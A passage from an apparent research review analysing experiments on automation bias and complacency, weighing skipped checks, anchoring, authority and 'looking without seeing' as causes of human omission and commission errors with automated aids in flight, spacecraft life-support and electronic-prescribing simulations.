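Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. People looked at all three fairly evenly throughout the experiment, although they should have learned to favour the 70% display if they were looking where failures were most likely. A display's reliability also had little effect on how well they detected failures. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default place one level of trust in the whole system. People detected fewer failures when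 the workload was high, as an account based on limited attention predicts.

Onnasch and colleagues got different results. They divided 65 students into five groups using a newer version of the simulation from the complacency experiments. One group had no aid, and the other four had alarms that reported 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the faults on the engine gauges. Students and alarms together monitored better than students without alarms at all four levels of reliability, and the group with the most reliable alarms did best. The students with the least reliable alarms had to put more effort into monitoring the gauges, and their relative performance on one of the other tasks declined.

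So these students adapted to a poor aid, while the people in Foroughi's experiment did not look more often at the worst of their three displays. The results could both be explained if people learn roughly how reliable their equipment is as a whole but have trouble tracking the reliability of several displays separately. That would still produce omission errors in the way the attentional account describes, but people would be adjusting how often they look to the average yield of the system rather than of each gauge.

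An earlier eye-tracking experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. Wickens and colleagues (2005), as Onnasch and colleagues describe their work, had people control a simulated drone while an alarm supported one of several tasks. When the alarm missed many events, people looked at the task it supported more than people without an alarm did, yet performed worse on it. If omission errors depended only on how often people looked, these people should have made the fewest. They may have looked at the wrong moments, or looked without noticing the event. The formula exp(−10*r*) allows for neither possibility, since it assumes that people look at random times and always notice when a gauge they look at is in the red.

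### Attention as a shared cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey extended the attentional account to both omission and commission errors. Researchers had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, in which people judge evidence badly. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attentional processes similar to those behind complacency. They concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role.

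They report that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, they report that automation bias occurs in both groups, affects teams as well as individuals, and leads to both omission and commission errors when an aid is imperfect. Training or instructions cannot prevent it.

These parallels make a shared cause plausible but are weak evidence for it, because many unrelated weaknesses affect experts as well as novices and persist despite practice. The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias is also too strong, since Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third.

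Parasuraman and Manzey propose that omission and commission errors arise from overlapping processes, a more modest claim than that they have a single cause, and harder to refute. If an experiment affects the two errors differently, the processes that do not overlap can explain the result. Their claim does rule out the possibility that people who follow wrong prompts have generally attended to the contrary evidence and merely weighed it badly.

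The experiment by Foroughi and colleagues allows a rough test, because the automation both missed events and raised false alarms. People failed to detect its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Inattention easily explains this, because only the false alarms prompted people to look. But the students in the flight task showed the opposite pattern, following 65% of wrong directives and missing 41% of unannounced events. The difference may be due to people's goals. Foroughi's participants were monitoring the automation, so they had reason to check an alarm, whereas the students had a target to track and could return to it soonest by pressing the button.

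If that is right, the prompt in the flight task drew students' attention without leading them to check the gauge, and many of the commission errors came from skipped checks. But a student who read the gauge and discounted it would have pressed the same button, and researchers could not tell which had happened from her miss rate or her average rate of looking.

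## Following wrong prompts: skipped checks, anchoring and authority

A student in the flight task who followed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid instead. Skitka tried to find out which was more likely by giving students written descriptions of emergencies, with both the computer's advice and the gauge readings, and asking what they would do. If people discount contrary evidence, they should still favour the computer when shown both, but the preference should disappear if they merely skip the check.

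### The written scenarios

In the aircraft scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke, and the aircraft becomes hard to handle. A computer message reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning that engine off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students had to answer questions about what each source recommended before continuing, so they must have known that the sources conflicted.

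Each student then chose an engine 18 times. For each choice, Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were each correct (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 combinations. (Parts of her report give the highest reliability as 99%.) A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The computer and the gauges had each level of reliability equally often, so a group that considered only reliability should average zero.

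In the car scenario, a driver had to decide whether to stop because the engine might be overheating. In the nuclear scenario, a shift supervisor had to decide whether to shut down a reactor. In these two scenarios, only one source indicated a problem, which was the computer for some students and the gauges for the others.

| Scenario | Students | What the two sources urged | Stated reliabilities | Mean score | Standard deviation |
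|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | Turning off different engines | 50%, 80%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 69 | Stopping or driving on | 50%, 80%, 90% | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | Shutting down or carrying on | 80%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.63 |

All three means are close to zero. In the aircraft scenario, students followed the computer in about half their choices, and the sample is large enough to put the true figure between roughly 46% and 55%. When one source was more reliable than the other, the great majority chose the more reliable one, whichever it was.

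The aircraft average hides a split in the students' scores. Few were near zero, and most clustered around −0.33 or +0.33. Skitka took this to mean that some people systematically prefer automated information and others gauges.

The positions of the peaks suggest a milder preference. In 12 of the 18 choices, one source was more reliable, and a student who always followed it would side with the computer six times and the gauges six times. In the other six, the sources were equally reliable. If that student always chose the computer in these ties, the score would be 6/18, or +0.33, and always choosing the gauges would give −0.33. A sample split evenly between these two habits would have a standard deviation of 0.33, very close to the one Skitka found. Many students may therefore have differed only in how they broke ties, which would never lead them to follow the less reliable source.

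This counts against discounting as an explanation of the flight task. Students in that task thought the gauges were more reliable than the aid. If they had noticed each conflict between the two and applied the rule that most students used in the aircraft scenario, they would have followed none of the wrong directives, but they followed 65% of them.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges. But the comprehension questions in her scenarios ruled out both skipped checks and looking without seeing. The scenario results are therefore evidence against discounting, but they don't show which of the other two explains the errors in the flight task.

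### A preference for action

The nuclear average also combines two different results, and the difference is larger here. When the computer recommended a shutdown, the mean score was 0.36, so students followed the computer in 68% of choices. When the gauges indicated a shutdown, the mean was −0.38, so students followed the gauges in 69%.

Suppose that a preference for the computer adds *c* to the score, and a preference for shutting down adds *a* when the computer recommends it and subtracts *a* when the gauges indicate it. Then *c* + *a* = 0.36 and *c* − *a* = −0.38, which gives *a* = 0.37 and *c* = −0.01. Students strongly favoured shutting down, and it made almost no difference to them which source supported it.

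The car scenario gave a similar result in a safe neighbourhood, where students tended to stop whichever source had reported the problem. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they showed no overall preference for stopping or driving on.

Anchoring on whatever they read first could also explain the students' results, because the source that urged action came first in the text. Students read about a computer alarm and then normal gauges, or about worrying gauges and then a computer that found nothing wrong. The aircraft scenario makes this explanation unlikely. The computer's message came first there too, but both sources urged action, and the mean was 0.01. If reading order had caused the 0.37, the aircraft mean should have been about as high.

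Skitka calls the preference for action a bias because it led people to follow the less reliable source. It may have been sensible caution. Suppose that a reactor is equally likely to be overheating or not, that an 80% reliable computer reports overheating while 90% reliable gauges look normal, and that the two err independently. The chance that the reactor is overheating is then

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%.

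A shutdown would cut electricity to thousands of people for hours, while carrying on might release radioactivity. At 31%, shutting down is easy to defend. The students' choices also varied with the consequences. They favoured a shutdown more strongly when overheating would endanger the public, and they no longer favoured stopping the car when that meant getting out in a dangerous area.

Whether it is a bias or caution, this preference makes commission errors in the flight task harder to interpret, because the wrong directives usually called for an unnecessary press. A student could have read the gauge correctly and pressed anyway because she thought an unnecessary press would do less harm than a missed event. She would then have made a commission error without skipping the check or trusting the aid more than the gauge.

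Some of the wrong directives could help to separate these explanations. Skitka mentions that students who knew to press the reset button when three gauges went into the red would press a different button if the aid told them to. Both responses are actions, so a preference for action can't explain the choice between them. If students followed these directives as often as directives to press a button when no press was needed, a preference for action would explain little of the 65%. Skitka gives only the total for all six directives, so we can't compare the two kinds.

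The preference makes people more likely to respond, so it should reduce omission errors if it affects them at all. Any commission errors it produces therefore have a different cause from the omission errors made in the same session.

### Checking alarms that are usually right or usually wrong

The scenarios measured what people chose when they had all the information. A preference for action could also affect whether people look for information. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested this with a monitoring task in which people could check an aid's cues against the raw data. The aid's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other.

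Both groups faced the same uncertainty, because doing the opposite of a cue that is wrong nine times out of ten is as reliable as following one that is right nine times out of ten. Yet only the people with mostly wrong cues put a lot of effort into checking. Günzler and Manzey interpret this as a general commission bias, in which people accept a small risk of error when they comply with a cue but not when they contradict it.

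Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found the same asymmetry in a simulated chemical plant. Eighty students ordered chemicals while an alarm system reported containers of substandard product. They could send a container for reworking, let it pass, or check it first. Checking took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct.

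A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Someone who complied with every alarm when 90% were correct would earn an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points per alarm, the same as someone who ignored every alarm when only 10% were correct. Checking would raise either average to 2, so both groups had the same reason to check.

Students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time checked nearly all of them, although the check almost always showed that nothing was wrong. When 90% were correct, the most common response was to comply without checking, though only four or five of the 16 students in that group did so almost every time. Students with the least accurate alarms made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 87% for students with the most accurate alarms.

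This suggests that a preference for action may lead people to skip checks, because the error they risk by complying, an unnecessary action, seems tolerable. The flight task had the conditions for this, since the directives were nearly always correct and following a wrong one usually resulted in an unnecessary button press.

The alarm experiments don't show whether people were reluctant to do nothing or reluctant to disagree with the system, because ignoring an alarm means doing both. In the nuclear scenario, which separated the two, people's choices depended on whether an option involved acting, not on whether it agreed with the system, but the study didn't record whether they checked the advice. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving people an aid that sometimes advises them to leave alone something they would otherwise change, and recording how often they check that advice.

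Günzler and Manzey also conclude that the asymmetry doesn't depend on risk, because their low-risk task produced almost the same pattern of checking as a riskier task in an earlier study. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) describes an experiment that varied perceived risk directly. People rechecked more at higher risk with every type of alarm system, and the increase was larger for systems prone to false alarms than for those prone to misses. So people seem to check more when more is at stake, though they still check some kinds of cue more than others.

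### What the scenarios leave out

Skitka's scenarios rule out one kind of discounting better than they rule out deference to authority. She told students exactly how often the computer and the gauges were correct, so they could not overestimate the computer. Their choices show that people don't give automation extra weight once they know its reliability, but not how much weight they give an aid whose reliability they have to guess.

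The students also had no joystick to attend to, no deadline, and no consequences if they chose wrongly. Someone who can compare two percentages without time pressure may still give in to an insistent message in a cockpit. Skitka wanted to see whether the preference for action would reappear in the flight task or a full simulator.

Some evidence suggests that people can make commission errors in a running task even after checking. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) review process-control experiments that recorded what participants looked at. They report that a minority followed a wrong diagnosis after opening everything they needed to reject it. Most of those who followed it had not checked fully, which supports Skitka's main conclusion but not the stronger claim that discounting never happens.

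Her personality data contain a hint about who might side with the computer even when the contrary evidence is visible. Students who did this were more closed-minded in the aircraft scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario, and more inclined to prefer order in the nuclear scenario. The correlations were all .26 or .27. Skitka did not regard this as a replicated finding, since the trait was different each time, and she tested enough traits that one weak correlation per study could easily be chance. But all three traits come from a questionnaire that measures the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer. That would fit the general shortcut better than it fits respect for computers.

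### Anchoring

The most direct test of anchoring would be to show everyone the same wrong advice, half of them before they form their own judgement and half after. If anchoring causes commission errors, the group that sees the advice first should make more of them.

A numerical judgement would allow a finer test than a choice between two buttons. Suppose a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells on a slide, and her final answer is (1 − *w*) × her own estimate + *w* × the aid's, where *w* is the weight she gives to the aid. Anchoring would mean that *w* is larger when the aid's number comes first, even though it is equally informative in either position. A *w* above zero wouldn't be enough to establish anchoring, because a good aid deserves some weight.

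The closest evidence from the cockpit comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, in which Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a system for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The versions differed in how much help the computer gave and when. One version caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of plan.

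The effect is large, and the pilots were professionals doing a task close to their own job. Smith and colleagues concluded from what the pilots said as they worked that the design had influenced both which options they explored and how they decided. This resembles anchoring, since a person who starts from a proposed route may never move far from it. It also resembles a skipped check, since a pilot who doesn't explore the alternatives never finds the evidence against the proposal. The timing and amount of help both varied, so the fourfold difference can't be attributed to timing alone.

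*Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* uses a drift diffusion model to examine more directly how people weigh evidence. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves until it reaches one of them. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it, as if their totals had started nearer to the system's answer.

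Anchoring predicts that the aid's answer gets a head start, but good reasoning also requires one. If an aid is right nine times out of ten, a person who has seen no other evidence should consider its answer nine times as likely as the alternative, other things being equal. The head start counts as anchoring only if it is larger than the aid's reliability justifies. In the model, evidence also built up more slowly when the system's recommendation was wrong. So besides setting the starting point, wrong advice may interfere with how people take in the evidence that contradicts it.

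The aircraft scenario is weak evidence against anchoring. All 70 students read the computer's recommendation before they read the gauges, and as a group they did not tend to favour it. But they had unlimited time to reconsider, and an anchor might have more effect on someone in a hurry.

### Authority

A test of authority would instead give people identical advice and vary only whether it carries an expert label.

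Günzler and Manzey's experiment comes close to this because they introduced the aid neutrally, as an "assistant system". People checked it in almost exactly the same pattern as people in the earlier study had checked an "alarm system". An alarm presumably sounds more authoritative than an assistant, so if authority had a strong effect, the patterns should have differed. However, the comparison is between two separate studies, and neither name presents the aid as an expert.

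In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey observe that most theories assume people's impression of a system's reliability determines their trust, which then guides their response. They add that recent research had failed to confirm that trust plays this mediating role. If people respond to an alarm according to how reliable they think it is, with trust adding nothing, they are acting on an estimate that may be mistaken. This is a weaker form of deference than giving up their own judgement to a superior.

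### Pilots and icing

The experiment that best supports discounting is Sarter and Schroeder (2001), *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

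Both displays helped when the aid was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. The unaided pilots provide the baseline for commission errors that the flight task lacked. Comparing the groups shows that wrong advice made pilots handle situations worse than they otherwise would have.

According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, the decline came mainly from pilots following the aid although it was contradicted by kinesthetic cues, which pilots feel through their bodies as the aircraft moves. Unlike a gauge reading, these cues reach pilots without a deliberate check, so skipped checks are a less natural explanation here than in the flight task. A preference for action doesn't explain much either, since ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane both require a response, and the pilots' difficulty was in choosing the right one.

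Wrong advice did more harm when it came from the command display and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Authority can explain the effect of familiarity, because people who compare their trust in an aid with their trust in themselves should defer more when they have less experience. The effect of the command display is harder to interpret, because an instruction may carry more authority than a description, but it may also let pilots act without first working out what kind of ice is present, which is when the contradiction would become obvious.

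Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe similar results from a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most damage when it named a single best option. But a more commanding aid evidently doesn't always make people more deferential. In their own experiment with 56 engineering students, automation bias occurred whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a response, or carried the response out once the student agreed. They also cite a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which people checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it, although the fixed veto period also gave them more time to check.

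The icing study would be strong evidence for discounting if the pilots had clearly felt that the aid was wrong, but they may not have. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the project to develop a system of this kind, on which Sarter also worked. The researchers wanted to build it because pilots find it difficult to sense how ice is changing an aircraft's performance and control. A pilot who felt only a vague change in handling could reasonably have followed a display that named the cause. Another might have been too busy flying the approach to notice the change. Either would have followed the aid against the physical cues without judging that it was probably wrong.

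## What people had checked before each error

The pilots in the icing study may have noticed that the aircraft's movements contradicted the display and followed the display anyway, or they may not have noticed. Counting their errors can't show which happened. To find out, an experimenter has to record what people looked at before they decided, and then determine what they noticed.

### A life-support system with hidden readings

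Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used this method with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which they described in a 2012 report. Five subsystems control the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run automatically until a part fails, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm light then comes on, an automated aid gives a diagnosis, and the participant has to decide whether to accept it. A repair takes 60 seconds, and a repair order for the wrong cause leaves the fault in place.

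Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of each subsystem's recent history. Each of these stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for 10 seconds. Each fault had its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out in advance which readings a person needed to see to confirm or reject a diagnosis. Most faults required two to four. The most complex also required the participant to adjust the system and watch how it responded. The program logged every click, so the researchers knew how much of the necessary checking each participant had done before deciding.

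At the same time, participants had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

In the flight task, the gauges were always on the screen. Here people have to click to see each reading, which may lead them to skip more checks. But someone who clicks on exactly the right readings has almost certainly decided to check the aid. If she still follows a wrong diagnosis, something must have gone wrong after that decision.

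### Eleven commission errors

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 engineering students. The students had first learned to find faults without the aid and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to check its diagnoses. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings compared.

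Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings he had opened. The fifth student could report the contradiction but couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid.

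Discounting was rare in this experiment, occurring in one case out of 11. But with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about two in five, so the experiment can't show that discounting is unimportant in general.

The evidence for the four cases of looking without seeing depends on the students' memories. Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there, the three students who reported a normal flow may have inferred what the reading should have been, either while looking at it or only when the researchers asked. The questions came straight after the decision, which left little time for a memory to change. But a student who saw the low flow and dismissed it might have preferred an answer that fitted the choice he had just made.

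Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. This suggests people who read attentively can usually pass the memory test. However, these students had noticed a conflict, which gave them a reason to remember the readings. A fairer comparison would stop the simulation after a correct diagnosis and ask the same questions. If many students also failed that test, inattentive checking would be a habit that causes harm only when the aid is wrong.

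### Experience of a wrong diagnosis

The aid gave half of the 88 students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (4.5%) made a commission error at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses just before the final one made no significant difference.

Reichenbach and colleagues compared checking over time among the students who worked through the longer sessions. When the aid was right, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This gap is small compared with the difference in errors. A few students may account for most of the unopened readings, or the early failure may also have made students read more attentively, which a log of clicks can't show.

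Students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after its early failure, then recovered as it gave about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. If trust directly controlled how much people check, the students should have checked less as their trust returned. Perhaps they had learned that checking was part of the job.

### Errors after a complete check

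Manzey and colleagues' 2012 article reports two experiments, but only one adds to the evidence from 2010. The other matches the 2010 report in its numbers of men and women, its four groups and its 11 errors, so it is almost certainly the same experiment. Counting it twice would double the apparent evidence for looking without seeing.

The additional experiment had 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had an aid that correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so few of the errors can be due to the fault's difficulty.

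Of the 18 students who followed the aid, 11 had opened all the necessary information and seven had not. The students who made the error and those who avoided it did not differ significantly in how much of this information they opened. From the click log alone, an experimenter might have concluded that most of these errors came from discounting.

But students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who accepted it had not noticed the conflict between the readings and the diagnosis, because noticing it should have made them slow down to think. They did not consider this conclusive, so they then questioned students about what they had seen.

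They were right to be cautious, because a student who quickly decided that the aid must know better would not have slowed down either. The average for students who made the error also includes the seven who checked incompletely. The timing and the memory test together make looking without seeing the most likely explanation for most errors after a complete check, but only the memory test distinguishes it from a quick decision to trust the aid.

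### What people learn from an aid miss

The wrong diagnoses in these experiments came with an alarm, so students could make only commission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 engineering students the chance to make both omission and commission errors, and analysed the results of 23. All the students heard in training that the aid could fail. For one group, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the researchers made sure these students learned of the misses. The other group practised with an aid that detected every fault. Neither group saw a wrong diagnosis during practice.

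In the main session, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if they did not respond to a missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| Measure | Experienced misses in training | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
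| Omission errors, first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors, second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all students because the groups did not differ detectably. The omission percentages are consistent with very small groups, such as 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10 at the first miss.

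Experiencing misses therefore made students monitor the system more while the aid was silent, but it didn't make them check diagnoses more thoroughly. This single dissociation is the reverse of the one in Skitka's training experiment, where training reduced only commission errors.

The commission errors are weaker evidence than they seem. By the time the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, both groups had encountered two misses in the main session. The group without misses in training had evidently learned from the first, because its omission error rate fell from 80% on that miss to 22.2% on the second. The two groups no longer differed much in experience, so we shouldn't expect their commission errors to differ much. The checking of the first nine diagnoses is better evidence, because the groups' experience still differed then.

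About three-quarters of the students made a commission error, following the aid's wrong diagnosis even though it had recently missed two faults. Whatever they had learned about relying on the aid when it gave no alarm, most of them did not apply it to the aid's diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse result, from a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more while the aid was silent, according to an exploratory analysis. A 2008 journal article by the same three researchers may report the same experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite that article as showing that students who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks, and that 21% of participants made a commission error.

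Researchers disagree about how well this kind of training works. Manzey and colleagues cite the 2008 article in support of exposing people to failures, while *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites it in a list of interventions that have had little success. Both descriptions could be fair if the training increased checking without clearly reducing errors. When only about a fifth of participants make an error, a reduction can easily go undetected in a small experiment.

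### One habit or two?

The two kinds of training produced a double dissociation in checking. People who had experienced misses monitored more while the aid was silent but didn't check its diagnoses more, and people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but didn't monitor more during silence. Because each kind of training made people more careful in only one way, a single general tendency to rely on the aid can't easily explain the results.

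Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena. They add that students who made one error were no more likely to make the other, and that students who monitored the system less did not also check diagnoses less. But there were at most 23 students, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

Their conclusion is also stronger than the dissociation requires. A person could learn from experience where it is worth looking, but learn this separately for times when the aid is silent and times when it gives a diagnosis. A miss would then make her monitor the system, and a wrong diagnosis would make her check diagnoses. This could produce the dissociation even if both errors resulted from the same process of learning to look less where looking rarely helps. Such a process would fit the argument in *Complacency and bias in human use of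 automation* that the errors have overlapping attentional causes.

The result counts against the idea that people have one level of trust in the whole aid. Foroughi's participants seemed to have a single level of trust for three similar displays, but the Berlin students may have found it easier to separate functions that require different actions, such as watching for a fault and checking a diagnosis.

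The Berlin experiments also disagree about how people come to make commission errors.

| Experiment | Students with the aid | Share who followed the wrong diagnosis | Share of these errors that came after a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, the sample of 56 | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 12.5% | 45% |

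Differences in how thoroughly the students checked explain part of the disagreement. Bahner's students opened about 60% of the relevant readings, while those in the other two experiments usually opened over 90% of the necessary ones. As people skip fewer checks, a larger share of the remaining errors must come after complete checks, even if looking without seeing has not become more common. The 61% therefore doesn't mean that looking without seeing is generally more dangerous than skipping checks. In Bahner's experiment, skipping checks was clearly more dangerous. Students who made the commission error had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who avoided it.

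### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both errors in a larger sample and included a control condition without the aid for each. The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine scenarios, which gave a brief patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient.

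The software gave no alerts in three scenarios and correctly warned about the dangerous medicine in another three. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Prescribing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and leaving out the safe one was a commission error. Students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to trust it over the alerts.

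| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

These are percentages of scenarios, since each student could contribute up to three scenarios to each column. There were 324 scenarios without alerts and 356 with wrong alerts. The numbers differ because the researchers excluded scenarios in which a planned interruption never occurred.

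The wrong alerts raised commission errors by 57 percentage points and omission errors by 29, so the aid contributed about twice as much to commission errors. Students made omission errors in more than three-quarters of the scenarios with wrong alerts, but they also missed about half of the dangerous medicines when they had no aid.

A preference for action can't explain the commission errors here, as it could in the flight task, because following a false alert meant not prescribing something. Caution might explain them, because leaving out a medicine can seem less risky than giving one that the software has warned against. Convenience could also have contributed, since students had to give a reason to override an alert.

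The two errors are hard to treat separately because whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also warned against a safe one in the same scenario. A student who had noticed that each list seemed to contain one problem could take the false alert as the answer and stop searching. Her commission error would then have caused her omission error. To find out how often this happened, an experimenter would need scenarios where the software missed the dangerous medicine and gave no alert.

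### What the students looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log of the same experiment to check whether students had opened the reference entry for the relevant medicine. They excluded the interrupted scenarios, which left 240 for each kind of alert. The table shows omission errors by whether the student had opened the entry for the dangerous medicine. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

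| | Opened the entry | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 40 errors in 113 scenarios (35.4%) | 73 in 127 (57.5%) |
| Correct alerts | 8 in 106 (7.5%) | 12 in 134 (9.0%) |
| Wrong alerts | 17 in 37 (45.9%) | 168 in 203 (82.8%) |

When the alerts were wrong, students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine a third as often as they did with no alerts. The attentional account predicts this drop, but reduced checking can't explain all the extra omission errors.

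Suppose the software's only effect was to reduce the number of scenarios where students opened the entry from 113 to 37. Without alerts, students made 73 errors in the 127 scenarios where they didn't open it. Even if they had also made an error in each of the 76 scenarios where the software stopped them from opening it, they would have made only 149 errors without opening the entry. They actually made 168, so the software probably also caused errors in scenarios where students would not have opened the entry anyway.

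In those scenarios, a student without alerts could still recognise the danger from her own knowledge. With the software running, she may have thought less about each medicine, or taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe. The log can't show whether either happened, because a student can check a prescription against her memory without clicking on anything. Any measure of sampling that counts what people open has the same limitation.

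Commission errors also rose when students didn't open the entry for the safe medicine that had triggered the false alert. When they did open it, they still made a commission error 45.9% of the time. The rate of omission errors after opening the relevant entry happens to be the same, but it comes from different scenarios.

Lyell and colleagues base the commission analysis on 227 scenarios in which the false alert appeared. The strength of the association they report implies that students opened the relevant entry in roughly a third to a half of these, so the commission figure is probably based on about 80 to 115 scenarios. The omission figure is based on only 37. The estimate of 80 to 115 is plausible because students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine in 44% of the scenarios where the software correctly warned them about it.

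If the estimate is about right, students had opened the entry before roughly a quarter to a third of the commission errors, compared with 17 of the 185 omission errors, or 9%. An alert shows the student which medicine to look up, and in this software it also gave direct access to the entry. Students had neither aid when no alert appeared. Skipped checks explain most errors of both kinds, but a larger share of the commission errors needs another explanation.

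### Errors after opening the reference

Lyell and colleagues link the errors that students made after opening an entry to the "looking without seeing" found in Berlin. The control condition, in which the software gave no alerts, makes this doubtful for omission errors. Students in that condition who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine still prescribed it in 35.4% of scenarios, and they can't have been deferring to the software or distracted by an aid.

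A drug reference is harder to use than a gauge because a student has to find the relevant warning in a long entry, understand it, and connect it with something in the patient's history. Some students will fail however carefully they read. The aid can account only for the increase from 35.4% to 45.9%, and an increase of that size could easily be chance. If every scenario is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 29.

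The students who opened the entry with alerts on may also have differed from those who opened it with alerts off. Perhaps those who still looked up an unflagged medicine when the software was running were the most careful, and would have made fewer errors than the rest in any condition. If so, the comparison understates the software's effect. It still rules out treating the whole 46% as evidence of automation bias.

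Commission errors are different, because most of those made after opening the safe medicine's entry do seem to depend on the alert. In the control condition, students with no alerts left out the safe medicine in only 7.4% of all scenarios. The rate among those who had opened its entry may have been somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to have been near 46%.

It is less clear what the students took from the entry, because nobody asked them immediately afterwards what it had said. Some may have looked at it without taking it in. Others may have read it properly and discounted it, or left the medicine out to be safe. A false alert is also hard to disprove, because a student has to conclude from the absence of a warning in the reference that there is no danger. Some students did this and overrode the alert, explaining that the reference listed no such interaction.

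In scenarios where students opened any reference, those who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time reading references, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. When alerts were wrong, students who made commission errors spent 23.6% of their time reading references, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. These differences don't show how the students' checking differed. Those who made errors may have read fewer entries, read them less carefully, or stopped as soon as they believed they had found the answer.

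### Complexity, interruptions and load

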